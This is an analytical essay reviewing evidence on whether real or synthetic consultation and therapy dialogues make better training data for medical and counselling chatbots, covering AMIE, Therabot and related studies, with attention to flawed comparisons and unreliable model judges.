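Yunxiang Li and colleagues (2023) built ChatDoctor by fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 patients' questions from the website HealthCareMagic, each with a doctor's answer. They tested it on questions from another site, iCliniq, using BERTScore, which measures how closely a reply resembles the doctor's. ChatDoctor scored about 0.845 and ChatGPT about 0.841. Even a bigger lead would be little evidence of safety. A measure of resemblance would rate "It is safe to stop lithium" and "It is not safe to stop lithium" as very similar because they use almost the same words.

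Two Chinese projects combined real doctors' replies with other material. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained HuatuoGPT on about 96,000 examples from doctors and 130,000 written by ChatGPT. They wanted the model to have the doctors' expertise and habit of asking questions, along with ChatGPT's fluency and detail. Some of their tests measured overlap with reference answers, which has the same weakness as ChatDoctor's test. In others, GPT-4 and human doctors compared replies, and HuatuoGPT beat ChatGPT in most cases. These comparisons are more informative, but it's unclear what the doctors' replies contributed to the result because the team also used reinforcement learning.

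Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Zhongjing on about 70,000 real multi-turn conversations. They also trained it further on medical text and had people with medical training rank its answers for reinforcement learning. Human experts and GPT-4 judged its safety, professionalism and fluency. Zhongjing beat other open Chinese medical models and matched the far larger ChatGPT in some respects. Several things had changed at once, so the comparison again can't isolate the effect of the real conversations.

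### AMIE's transcripts and simulated patients

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues built the original version by fine-tuning Google's PaLM 2 (*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, 2024). They licensed 98,919 transcripts of visits to more than 1,000 American clinicians over ten years, and used about nine in ten for training. The transcripts averaged 150 turns.

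This collection was large but covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. The transcripts were also full of interruptions, slang, sarcasm and references to things that only the people in the room could see. The team therefore added simulated consultations about 5,230 conditions.

To make a simulated dialogue, AMIE wrote a patient's history from web pages about the condition. It then played the patient, the doctor and a moderator who decided when the conversation was over. Next, it played a critic who knew the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve, for example by asking fewer questions at once. The doctor then started again with the same patient, and the team repeated this step twice. Each round of fine-tuning used 11,686 simulated dialogues, and the improved model generated the dialogues for the next round.

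The simulated dialogues averaged only 21 turns and suited text chat better than the transcripts did. However, a language model played the patient and was instructed to answer honestly, and the doctor always had to reach a diagnosis and a plan. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that this ending is unrealistic for some conditions and that the simulations missed much of the variety in patients' personalities and motives.

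### AMIE against physicians

In the first trial, 20 trained actors played patients in 149 scenarios. Each actor had two text conversations per scenario, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then rated both conversations. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians'. The specialists rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26, including many about empathy.

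The conditions favoured AMIE. Physicians rarely take a history by live text chat, and those in the study had only two practice sessions. AMIE also wrote longer, better-organised replies, which may have looked more caring and helped raters guess who wrote them. The actors may have described their symptoms more clearly than real patients would. The scenarios included no psychiatry or paediatrics.

In a further test, the team had AMIE make diagnoses from the physicians' conversations. As graded by a model, these were about as accurate as the diagnoses from AMIE's own conversations, and more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at getting information out of patients, and better at interpreting it. Consultation data should mainly help with the questioning, so much of the advantage in interpretation could have come from PaLM 2's general knowledge, or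 from the medical exam questions that were also in the training data.

The closest thing to a test of the dialogue data compared simulated dialogues written before and after the critic's feedback. AMIE itself, acting as the judge, rated the later ones higher. But the team reported no comparison between a model trained only on transcripts and one trained only on simulations, so the trial can't show whether training on transcripts of 89,000 real visits improved AMIE's conversations.

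### Rewriting the transcripts

In *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*, Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the real transcripts, removing interruptions, notes such as "[laughing]", irrelevant details and things that make no sense in a text chat, such as physical examinations. They also used it to rewrite the older simulated dialogues, which had other problems, such as a lack of recommendations to the patient.

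Many of the transcripts were of follow-up visits but did not include the patient's earlier history. The team had Gemini invent a suitable background for each and placed it in the instructions before the conversation. This reduces the risk that the model will talk to strangers as if it had met them before, but if the guessed background is wrong, it could teach the model the wrong reason for the doctor's reply.

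The team also generated new courses of treatment lasting up to three visits, including test results between visits. Another program rejected dialogues if the doctor made unsafe statements, diagnosed too early or claimed to remember things the patient had never said. After fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the combined data, the team used reinforcement learning with preferences from clinicians and a model. A separate program, which could search 627 clinical guidelines, wrote the treatment plans.

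In the trial, 21 actors played patients in 100 scenarios, each with three visits to AMIE and three to one of 21 primary care physicians. Many patients had several illnesses or didn't tell the whole truth, which made the scenarios harder than simple descriptions of symptoms. Specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 74% of the physicians' plans, but the gap was no longer statistically significant at later visits. AMIE's treatments were sufficiently precise in at least 90% of cases at every visit, compared with 67% to 70% for the physicians. On ten aspects of managing an illness, raters typically scored AMIE and the physician equally half the time, and usually scored AMIE higher the rest of the time.

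The trial is good evidence for the whole system on acted cases, but it didn't compare original transcripts with rewritten ones. The system also differed from the first version in its base model, dialogues, reinforcement learning and access to guidelines. Rewriting the transcripts is a sensible repair, but its effect on patients is unknown.

### AMIE with real patients

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a version of AMIE with real patients in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They built it by prompting Gemini 2.5 Pro, without medical fine-tuning. The team used clinicians' feedback and conversations with simulated patients to improve the prompts rather than to train the model.

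| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | PaLM 2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later 2.5 Flash |
| Dialogues used for fine-tuning | Real transcripts and simulations | Rewritten transcripts and simulations, including repeat visits | None |
| Who played the patient | 20 actors | 21 actors | 100 real patients |

The patients had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Up to five days before the visit, each talked to AMIE by text while a physician watched. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient seemed to be in danger or very distressed, if AMIE might cause harm, or if the patient asked. No physician had to stop a chat. The physicians made remarks to three patients, once because AMIE treated a past operation as upcoming. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which appeared after The Lancet published the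 study, reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats. Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026) announced the publication in October.

For the 98 patients who also kept their appointments, the team looked up the final diagnosis eight weeks later. AMIE's list had included it in 88 cases, and its first suggestion was correct in 55. Physicians who didn't know the source rated AMIE and the patients' own clinicians about the same on their diagnoses and the safety of their plans, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money.

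Unlike AMIE, the clinicians could examine the patient. Most of those who answered a survey had also read AMIE's conversation before the appointment, which may have improved their plans. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, and it was too small to detect uncommon harms. It also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had sent for emergency care, so it provides little evidence about the situations that worry developers most.

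Even so, two patients from excluded groups entered the study. The clinic had recorded other reasons for their appointments, but one patient's real concern was related to pregnancy and the other's to mental health. The team ended their participation when this became clear. An actor working from a scenario has a hidden concern like this only if someone writes it into the scenario.

Google has continued to test AMIE with actors, including a video version that guides patients through a physical examination. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* announces a larger trial with the healthcare company Included Health. The trial will recruit real patients across the United States and compare the AI with standard care. It could show whether the good results hold outside one clinic, but not whether fine-tuning on real conversations would improve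 them.

### Real and synthetic heart consultations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, compared real consultations directly with synthetic ones. They recorded 256 interviews at a Chinese hospital with patients who might have coronary heart disease. The interviews collected information before the main consultation, so the doctor didn't have to give a diagnosis.

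From each recording, the team extracted a patient profile with age, symptoms, mood, way of speaking, and whether the patient or a relative was talking. They varied these details to make 5,120 profiles. One copy of the model Qwen3-32B played the patient, and another played a doctor who followed a tree of questions based on clinical guidelines and the real interviews. After automatic checks and corrections, the team had 9,714 synthetic dialogues.

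The simulated patients were much more uniform than the real ones. Real interviews averaged 34 turns with a standard deviation of 12, whereas an equal number of synthetic interviews averaged 43 with a standard deviation of 4. The synthetic sentences were also longer. The team had already removed some of the real variety by cutting small talk, such as a patient's remark about a happy event at home, from the recordings. This saves time in a heart clinic, but it would be risky in psychiatry, where such remarks can reveal a person's state of mind.

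Three experts scored 50 real and 50 synthetic dialogues out of 10 on several criteria. Their average scores ranged from 9.67 to 10 for the real dialogues and from 7.51 to 8.49 for the synthetic ones. The model DeepSeek-V2, given the same task, scored the two sets almost equally (8.78 to 9.18 for the real dialogues and 8.40 to 9.06 for the synthetic ones). A developer who relied on that model would have concluded that the synthetic dialogues were nearly as good as real ones. The experts' scores may also depend on what the synthetic dialogues are compared with. When experts rated the method that generated them alongside weaker methods, they gave it between 9.17 and 9.56.

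The team then fine-tuned three models to conduct the interview, using a mix of the real and synthetic dialogues. The table shows each model before and after fine-tuning.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key medical information collected | 16% to 47% | 36% to 23% | 29% to 45% |
| Repeated questions | 80% to 19% | 28% to 67% | 31% to 8% |
| Irrelevant or unnecessary questions | 90% to 39% | 39% to 76% | 45% to 32% |
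| Interviews ended at a suitable point | 0% to 51% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.5% |

Two models improved greatly and one became much worse. The two smaller models share the same basic Llama design, so the same dialogues can help one model and harm another with a similar design. One possible reason for the decline is that the DeepSeek models have learned to write out their reasoning before they answer, and ordinary dialogues contain no reasoning to imitate. But the larger DeepSeek model improved, so this can't be the whole explanation.

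The experiment doesn't show whether real dialogues were better training material than synthetic ones. Li and colleagues didn't train any model on the real dialogues alone, and those dialogues made up less than 3% of the mixture. They also used the same small model, GLM-4-9B, to select dialogues for correction and to evaluate the fine-tuned models. Its biases could therefore have affected both the training data and the final scores.

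### Ambulance crews and clinical notes

Another 2026 study, *EMSDialog* (Ge, Murtaza and colleagues), did train models on each source separately. Its goal was to identify a patient's condition as early as possible from an ambulance crew's conversation. The researchers had 89 dialogues between people for training, generated about 4,400 more from real ambulance reports, and tested the models on 60 other human dialogues.

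After the more effective of two training methods, a model with 4 billion parameters gave these final answers:

| Training data | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| 89 human dialogues | 67% |
| About 4,400 synthetic dialogues | 79% |
| Both | 84% |

The synthetic set had fifty times as many dialogues, so its lead over the human set is weak evidence about the quality of an individual dialogue. Adding the 89 human dialogues to the synthetic set improved accuracy by almost five percentage points, which is a useful gain from so few examples but amounts to about three of the 60 test cases. A general model eight times as large got 81% right without any fine-tuning.

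The label "real" is also misleading here. Ge and colleagues took their human dialogues from two collections that their own overview lists as role-plays, so people spoke the words but acted out the emergencies. The synthetic dialogues are about real emergencies, although the speech is invented. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets for Dialogue Processing in Clinical Contexts* (2025) argues for this reason that "real" and "synthetic" are the ends of a continuum. It classifies data by whether people or machines left the original words alone, altered them or produced new ones. AMIE's rewritten transcripts would count as altered by a machine, even though every patient in them was real.

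The most controlled part of the ambulance study compared six methods of turning the same reports into the same number of synthetic dialogues. Models trained on dialogues generated from a single plain instruction reached 72% accuracy. Those trained with the team's method, which planned each conversation and repeatedly checked it against the report, reached 79%. Since the reports and number of dialogues were the same, the seven-point difference came from how the dialogues were written. But the experiment tested whether models could name a diagnosis, so it doesn't show how to teach them to reply well.

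*MedSynth* (2025) also tests models that turn a consultation into a doctor's note. It compares two versions of Llama 3 8B trained only on synthetic data, one on MedSynth's dialogues and the other on an equal number from NoteChat. A panel of language models preferred the MedSynth version's notes in 95% of comparisons. Much of this gap was unrelated to realism, because NoteChat's examples lack the standard structure that the test required.

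Adding about 10,000 MedSynth dialogues to 67 from Aci-Bench, the collection used for the test, produced almost no gain. The panel preferred the result to that of training on the 67 alone in 52.5% of comparisons, where 50% would be a tie. A small set that closely resembles the intended use can apparently provide most of the benefit of training. Part of Aci-Bench consists of doctors talking to volunteers who acted out symptoms, so the 67 are not all recordings of real patients either.

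### Does medical fine-tuning still help?

General models have improved so much that any medical training now has to improve on a strong starting point. *Medmarks* (2026) uses a large collection of medical tests to compare six recent medical models with the general models they came from. The medical models did better on most of the datasets. For example, Baichuan-M2 had an average win rate of 0.552, compared with 0.500 for its base model, though the comparison is not quite fair because only Baichuan-M2 reasons before it answers.

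*Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports less favourable results on tasks based on real clinical records. Several medical models that had improved on exam questions did worse on these tasks than their base models. They included a version of MedGemma, a family that *Medmarks* also tested. Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the general-purpose Qwen3-8B had the highest average score. The largest general models scored far higher than all the small medical ones.

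Both results can be right because the studies used different tests. Most medical training sets come from exams or synthetic text. Fine-tuning on them can raise exam scores while making a model worse at reading untidy medical records. Training on real material might reduce this distribution shift. But the medical models in these studies learned from many kinds of text, so their failures aren't evidence against training on conversations in particular.

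In psychiatry, *PsychBench* (2025) finds only a slight benefit. It compares HuatuoGPT2, a successor to HuatuoGPT, with the general model Baichuan2 on five clinical tasks. HuatuoGPT2 was a little better or about equal on most measures. But it was slightly worse or no better on the main diagnosis and some measures of medication advice, which are among the measures that matter most to someone asking about lithium.

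Fine-tuning can work well for a narrow task. In *MIMIC-SR-ICD11* (2025), small medical models beat ChatGPT at assigning standard diagnostic labels to patients' accounts of their illness. The gains were largest on a score that gives rare diagnoses the same weight as common ones. Unlike a conversation, such a task has a fixed set of answers and its own vocabulary, both of which a model can learn from examples.

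Fine-tuning also doesn't always teach the subject matter of the examples. *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?* (2025) describes versions of Llama 3.1 8B that were each trained on one of six medical specialties. The model trained on a specialty never had the best score on that specialty's test. For example, the neurology model had the highest score on the cardiology test, 69.9%. Perhaps the training mainly taught a way of answering medical questions, which the models could learn from any specialty's data. Something similar may have happened with Med-PaLM, which became more careful without becoming more accurate.

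A hospital that must keep its records on its own computers may still benefit from fine-tuning a small model, provided it tests the result on its own cases. There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning helps the strongest general models. *Medmarks* predicts that further medical training will improve them too, but the third version of AMIE did well without it. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes that there is no conclusive evidence of an advantage in everyday practice.

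### Replies, users and the missing comparison

These studies add to the case against training a strong model to copy doctors' replies from ordinary practice. HuatuoGPT supplemented doctors' answers with ChatGPT's, and Google rewrote its transcripts before reusing them. AMIE scored higher than physicians on many measures in two trials with actors. Still, even a small contribution from clinicians led Med-PaLM, an early model, to give far fewer harmful answers.

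There is less evidence about the user's side of the dialogue. Ge's result suggests that conversations between people add something to a large synthetic set, and Li's measurements show that simulated patients vary too little. Such variety matters because some people leave out important symptoms, as members of the public did in Bean's experiment, or reveal their real concerns only during the conversation, as two patients did with AMIE. But none of these projects trained otherwise identical models on real and invented patients' messages and compared their replies to new patients. The case for real messages therefore rests mostly on what synthetic ones lack, rather than on a measured benefit to the people who receive the replies.

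Data sources are difficult to compare fairly because they differ in many other ways. AMIE's real visits were spoken, were seven times as long as the simulated ones, and covered fewer conditions. A team could shorten them and turn them into text chats, but then it would no longer be testing the original transcripts. Dataset sizes are just as hard to equalise. Li had 256 real dialogues and Ge had 89 human ones, while both could generate thousands. Using equal numbers would isolate the effect of quality but remove the main advantage of synthetic data, its volume.

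Few outsiders can repeat the experiments, because privacy rules limit who may use real consultations. *A Typology of Synthetic Datasets* describes one team whose access to its transcripts was so restricted that it trained a model on them and used that model's output for the rest of its work. Companies with plenty of data usually want the best product, so they change the base model, the data and the training method together.

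Li's team could run a cleaner test with the material it already has, by holding back 56 of the real interviews for testing and training three copies of one model. The first would train on the other 200 real interviews, the second on 200 synthetic interviews about the same complaints, and the third on the same 200 real interviews after a model had rewritten only the doctor's side. Comparing the first copy with the third would show the effect of rewriting the doctor's replies. Comparing all three with a model trained on the full synthetic set would show how much quantity can compensate for the lack of real interviews. Models of this size are cheap to fine-tune, so most of the money would go to physicians, who would judge the results without knowing which model had produced them.

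## Evidence from counselling models

Nicholas Jacobson, a clinical psychologist, and Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist, began developing the therapy chatbot Therabot at Dartmouth College in 2019. Most medical teams trained and tested one model, but the Therabot team replaced its training data twice after bad results, so it can describe what each kind of data produced.

### Therabot's three sets of training data

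The first version learned from hundreds of thousands of conversations on peer-support forums. These were easy to obtain, and research on cancer survivors had found that people who take part in such forums often feel better. The team then told the model they felt depressed and asked what to do. It replied that it felt depressed every day, had no energy to get out of bed and wanted its life to be over, Jacobson recalled on the podcast Depresh Mode.

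Fellow sufferers often answer a forum post by describing their own illness. A chatbot that copies these replies claims to have an illness it doesn't have, and it may copy people who were still in despair when they wrote.

The team next trained a model on thousands of videos that psychologists watch to learn how therapy works. Some showed consenting patients and others showed actors, according to *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (What's Your Problem?, 2025), another interview with Jacobson. The new model answered the same question with "Mm-hm" and then "go on". Within about five turns, it usually traced the user's problems to their mother or parents. The team considered about one reply in ten acceptable.

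Jacobson's team then wrote its own dialogues. They worked chapter by chapter through treatment manuals tested in randomised trials and chose the techniques that would work in a text chat. For each dialogue, they invented a patient with a problem and a personality, then wrote the patient's messages and the ideal replies. A second team member reviewed every dialogue before it entered the training data. About six months before ChatGPT's release, or around spring 2022, the team judged 90% of the replies to be what they wanted. The Daily Beast's *The Strange, Nervous Rise of the Therapist Chatbot* gives the same figure, and Jacobson called the other 10% "weird".

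The team spent the next two years on safety. They tried to provoke harmful replies, for example by asking for help losing weight, which could endanger someone with an eating disorder, or by discussing whether a suffering person should be able to end their life. Whenever the model responded badly, they added training data on that weakness, until they could find no more weaknesses.

More than 100 people had spent over 100,000 hours on the project by 2025, though the earlier model that scored nine in ten took less. Many of the writers, including postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, were not qualified clinicians, although Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that the team included a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist. Much of the expertise in these "expert-written" dialogues probably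 came from the manuals.

### How much the data explains

Jacobson concluded that the problem was the data rather than the models, and the kind of mistakes the models made supports him. A model that was simply too weak would have given vague or incoherent replies, but the first version wrote like a forum user and the second like a therapist on film.

The jump from one in ten to nine in ten is weaker evidence because language models improved quickly between 2019 and 2022, and the team changed models as new ones came out. Jacobson told Hepburn that the later trial used Falcon and Llama 2. Both appeared in 2023, so the version that scored nine in ten must have used an older model. He also said that successive models behave alike when trained on the same data. This is plausible, but the interviews include no scores for a single model trained on each of the three datasets. Jacobson's account is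 more specific than the Valley News (2026) report that Dartmouth trained its own model from scratch. He used the phrase "from scratch" about the dataset, which may explain the confusion.

The team that decided what an ideal reply looked like and wrote dialogues to match also judged the model by the same standard. Clinicians from another school of therapy might have scored the model lower, given how much psychiatrists disagreed about replies in the rating study described earlier. Jacobson doesn't say in these interviews how many replies the team rated, or whether the raters knew which version of the model had written each one.

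The videos were a poor test of real sessions too, since some of the patients were actors and the purpose was teaching. And they recorded speech. A therapist in a room responds to things that a transcript leaves out, such as tears or a clenched jaw. If *z* stands for that missing information, a model trained on the transcript learns an average over everything *z* might have been:

$$p(r \mid h) = \sum_z p(z \mid h)\,p(r \mid h, z)$$

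Suppose clients who ask "I'm depressed, what should I do?" are equally often tearful, angry, frightened or blank. In each case the therapist says "Mm-hm" 30% of the time and otherwise gives a reply that suits the client's expression. Each of the four suitable replies makes up 17.5% of the replies in the transcripts, while "Mm-hm" makes up 30%. The model's most likely reply is therefore "Mm-hm", although the therapist gave a more specific reply 70% of the time in all four cases.

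Transcripts of even the best therapists would have the same problem. Logs of therapy by text message would have much less of it, because the therapist, like a text chatbot, sees only the client's words. Therabot's second failure is therefore a good reason not to train a text chatbot on unedited speech, but it is little evidence about typed sessions.

### The randomised trial

Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had screened positive for symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or for a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave 106 participants immediate access to the chatbot, Therabot, and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without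 prompts for another four.

In the first four weeks, average scores on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 points in the waiting-list group. The 3.5-point difference is a better estimate of Therabot's effect than the full 6.13-point drop. The Therabot group also improved significantly more on anxiety and eating-disorder symptoms, and all these advantages remained after eight weeks.

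Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* highlights a 51% fall in depressive symptoms, a 31% fall in anxiety and a 19% fall in concerns about weight and body image among Therabot users. Some of that change would have happened without the chatbot, as the waiting-list group shows.

Users sent Therabot an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours on it. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Some wrote just to check in, and several told it that they loved it.

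Staff also monitored the conversations, intervening 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. Jacobson instead says that he read nearly every message within about an hour during the first half of the trial, and that the team contacted people afterwards if a reply was wrong. The corrections fit his account better, since a reviewer who approved each message in advance could have blocked the inappropriate ones.

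Staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000, assuming about 100 users sent 260 messages each and Therabot answered every one. Staff stepped in when a reply was inappropriate, a much lower standard than the team had used when it scored one reply in ten as unsatisfactory, so the uncorrected replies were not necessarily good.

Many of the corrections concerned medical advice. Some users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease and asked how to treat it, and Therabot answered as if it were a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable but wanted the chatbot to refer people to a physician. The team had not anticipated such questions, and writers working from psychotherapy manuals have little reason to invent them.

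The trial is good evidence that Therabot, with staff watching, helps people more than a waiting list does. John Torous, a psychiatrist who was not involved, told the New York Times that the design can't show whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have worked as well. Jacobson replied that most people with these conditions get no treatment, so a waiting list is a reasonable comparison. He also told the student newspaper, The Dartmouth, that people on the list were free to seek other care (*Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025). The comparison answers the public health question of whether Therabot is better than what people have now, but not Torous's question about why it works.

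The trial also cannot show that written dialogues were the right training data. Besides the fine-tuned model, users got daily prompts, a crisis button, programs that detected risk, and researchers who might contact them. Isolating the effect of the dialogues would have required another group with the same app and supervision but a version of Llama 2 that had only been prompted to act as a therapist. Comparing data sources would have required a third group whose model was trained on real sessions.

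Newer trials use stronger comparisons. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot based on solution-focused therapy, ordinary ChatGPT, or questionnaires alone. A trial like this can test whether a specialised chatbot beats a general one, but the two usually differ in more than their training data.

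Jacobson plans to compare Therabot directly with human therapists. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that several trials were finishing or about to start in July 2026. It also reports that he and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs, to bring the chatbot to the public. This gives them a financial interest in the results. As of August 2026, people could use Therabot only in approved research.

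### Rewritten sessions against synthetic ones

Other researchers have compared data sources more directly, using small models and no patients. They usually use Psych8k to represent real therapy. June Liu and others made this dataset in 2023 by having GPT-4 rewrite about 260 hour-long counselling sessions as some 8,000 separate questions and answers. The clients' problems are real, but the wording on both sides is GPT-4's, and each example contains only one reply. *Roleplaying with Structure* (Vu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) labels the dataset "real-world", while *MAGneT* (Mandal, Chakraborty and Gurevych, 2025) discusses it with the synthetic datasets.

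Vu's team compared it with two synthetic sets. For the first, CACTUS, GPT-4o generated almost a million messages of cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The team built the second, SQPsych, from anonymous questionnaires answered by 2,090 people in two German cities, some with major depression and some without. One model plays a client with those answers and another plays the therapist. The team made seven versions, each with a different open model, and ran all the models on its own computers because the questionnaires' terms of use forbid sending the answers to a company such as OpenAI.

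Vu and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on each set. One test contained 1,612 questions from mock licensing exams for counsellors. In the others, the model had to identify errors in a client's thinking, the client's core beliefs (such as being helpless or unlovable), and beliefs from a more detailed list. The table gives F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are lowered by both missed and wrongly applied labels.

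| Fine-tuning data | Exam, direct answer | Exam, reasoning first | Thinking errors | Core beliefs | Detailed beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Psych8k | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| CACTUS | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| SQPsych, generated by Gemma | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Psych8k and this version of SQPsych are within 0.03 of each other on every test, so the scores give no reason to prefer either rewritten or synthetic sessions. All three sets made the model worse at the exam and at identifying detailed beliefs. Vu and colleagues suggest that their models had learned to hold back deep beliefs to avoid overwhelming clients, but identifying beliefs was a classification test that involved no client.

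Therapists, however, preferred the SQPsych model to the ones trained on Psych8k and CACTUS, and to the original Llama, which had done best on the exam. They compared the models' replies blind. Each reply answered a single message from a set of 120 that other researchers had designed to expose chatbots' weaknesses. Fine-tuning may have improved the model's manner but caused it to lose some knowledge.

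However, the therapists often judged SQPsych and Psych8k equal, and the comparison's design favoured SQPsych. The team chose the Gemma version from seven candidates trained on synthetic data because of its high test scores, whereas Psych8k had only one candidate. The test also used single messages, so it couldn't show whether SQPsych's longer dialogues had taught the model to handle a whole conversation.

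Vu's team also made a version of SQPsych without the questionnaire answers, using only facts such as age, education and family background. Two psychotherapists scored samples of both versions without knowing which version they were reading. The therapist's side scored higher with the questionnaires for six of the seven generating models, but the client's side hardly changed. Real information from the questionnaires apparently improved the simulated therapists more than the simulated clients, though this is only weak evidence because the sample had just five dialogues from each model in each version.

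### What model judges miss

The same experiment shows why developers shouldn't rely on language models to choose between datasets. Four models, including GPT-4o, scored the same 35 dialogues as the psychotherapists. The models gave nearly perfect scores, while the psychotherapists were much stricter. The model judges ranked Nemotron's dialogues second for therapist skill and Qwen2.5's among the worst, but the psychotherapists gave Qwen2.5's dialogues 15.2 points out of 18, just behind the best, and Nemotron's only 13.2. The model judges agreed with one another more closely than with the psychotherapists, so adding more of them may make a verdict look more reliable without making it more accurate.

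Human judgement was not very consistent either. The psychotherapists' intraclass correlation was 0.45, higher than in the psychiatrists' study but still only moderate.

Mandal and colleagues found a more specific bias. Their method, MAGneT, divides the counsellor's work between several models. One plans the therapy, and five draft replies that each use a different technique, which are reflecting the client's feelings, asking a question, suggesting a solution, reassuring the client that their reaction is normal, and explaining something about their condition. Another model chooses which techniques to use, and the last combines the drafts. When the client had a negative attitude, simpler methods scored better than MAGneT on GPT-4o's estimates of the client's emotions. Psychologists who read such sessions preferred MAGneT's on all nine of their criteria. The team's explanation is that good therapy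 challenges unwilling clients, who then express more distress, and that this distress lowered MAGneT's scores. A developer who used GPT-4o's estimates to select training data would remove some of the most useful conversations.

Psychologists preferred MAGneT's sessions to those of the strongest alternative in 77.2% of comparisons. Llama 3 8B also showed better therapy skills after fine-tuning on MAGneT's sessions than after fine-tuning on the next best set. GPT-4o scored these skills from 0 to 6, and the difference was about 0.4 points, or 6.9% of the scale.

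Neither result compares synthetic sessions with real ones. The strongest alternative is labelled Psych8k, but Mandal's team reused only the instructions from that project and had Llama 3 generate new sessions with them. A reader who saw only the tables could easily conclude that MAGneT had beaten real therapy. In another of the team's tests, a single 70-billion-parameter model generated better sessions than MAGneT's small models did together, so a stronger generator may matter more than an elaborate method.

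Graph2Counsel (Mandal et al., 2026) generates sessions from diagrams of a client's psychology. The diagrams make the simulated client's thoughts and feelings more coherent than a list of symptoms would, but the conversation is still invented.

MentalChat16K, which Xu, Wei and others released in 2025, contains both synthetic and real data. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote about 9,800 of its question-and-answer pairs, on a wide range of mental health topics. About 6,300 more come from real conversations between health coaches and people caring for a relative in palliative or hospice care, paraphrased by a small Mistral model. The two parts are hard to compare because they differ in subject as well as source. A model trained on the real part might respond better to a grieving daughter and worse to a student with panic attacks because of the subject alone. A fair test would compare the real part with synthetic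 pairs about caring for a dying relative, either selected from the dataset or newly generated.

### Companies that train on real therapy

Some companies take the opposite approach to Therabot's and advertise their experience with real patients. Talkspace trained its chatbot, Tee, partly on the client messages described earlier. These messages should suit a chatbot far better than Therabot's videos did, because both people typed and neither could see the other's face. But they have a different timing problem, since a therapist on the platform may answer hours later, when the client's mood has changed.

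Published research on Talkspace mostly concerns its human therapists. For example, Hull, Malgaroli and others followed more than 10,000 of its clients in 2020. Good results from those therapists would make their messages more attractive as training data, but wouldn't show that a model trained on them gets similar results.

Slingshot AI released Ash in 2025 and presents it as a model built for mental health and trained on real clinical data. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports on 305 adults who used the company's model in everyday life. Two of the four authors work for Slingshot, and the study had no control group. In the Therabot trial, people on the waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks. Without a control group, that improvement would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. Even a perfect trial of Ash would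 not show whether the clinical data, the underlying general model or the app's design had helped.

Lyra Health, which provides therapy through employers, announced a chatbot in October 2025 for milder problems such as stress, burnout and poor sleep. It calls the product "clinical-grade" and cites its experience treating patients. Like Talkspace's, Lyra's established research is on care provided by people. "Clinical-grade" has no fixed scientific meaning for a chatbot, so a buyer would still need to know what the company trained the model on, who wrote the replies, and how users fared compared with similar people who didn't have it.

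These companies may well have better data than any university. Talkspace could test that cheaply by training one copy of a model on client messages and another on dialogues its therapists write, then having outside clinicians compare the replies. Until one of these companies publishes such a test, their claims about training data remain unverified marketing.

### What real sessions could teach

The best argument for real sessions is that they show what happens when therapy doesn't go to plan. Suppose a counsellor asks the client who stopped taking lithium how much they are sleeping, and the client answers, "You sound like my wife." Someone writing both sides of this dialogue will probably make the counsellor's next reply work. In a real session, the counsellor might apologise, try a joke, get another angry answer and return to the subject of sleep ten minutes later. A model could learn from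 this when to press a point and how to recover after annoying someone.

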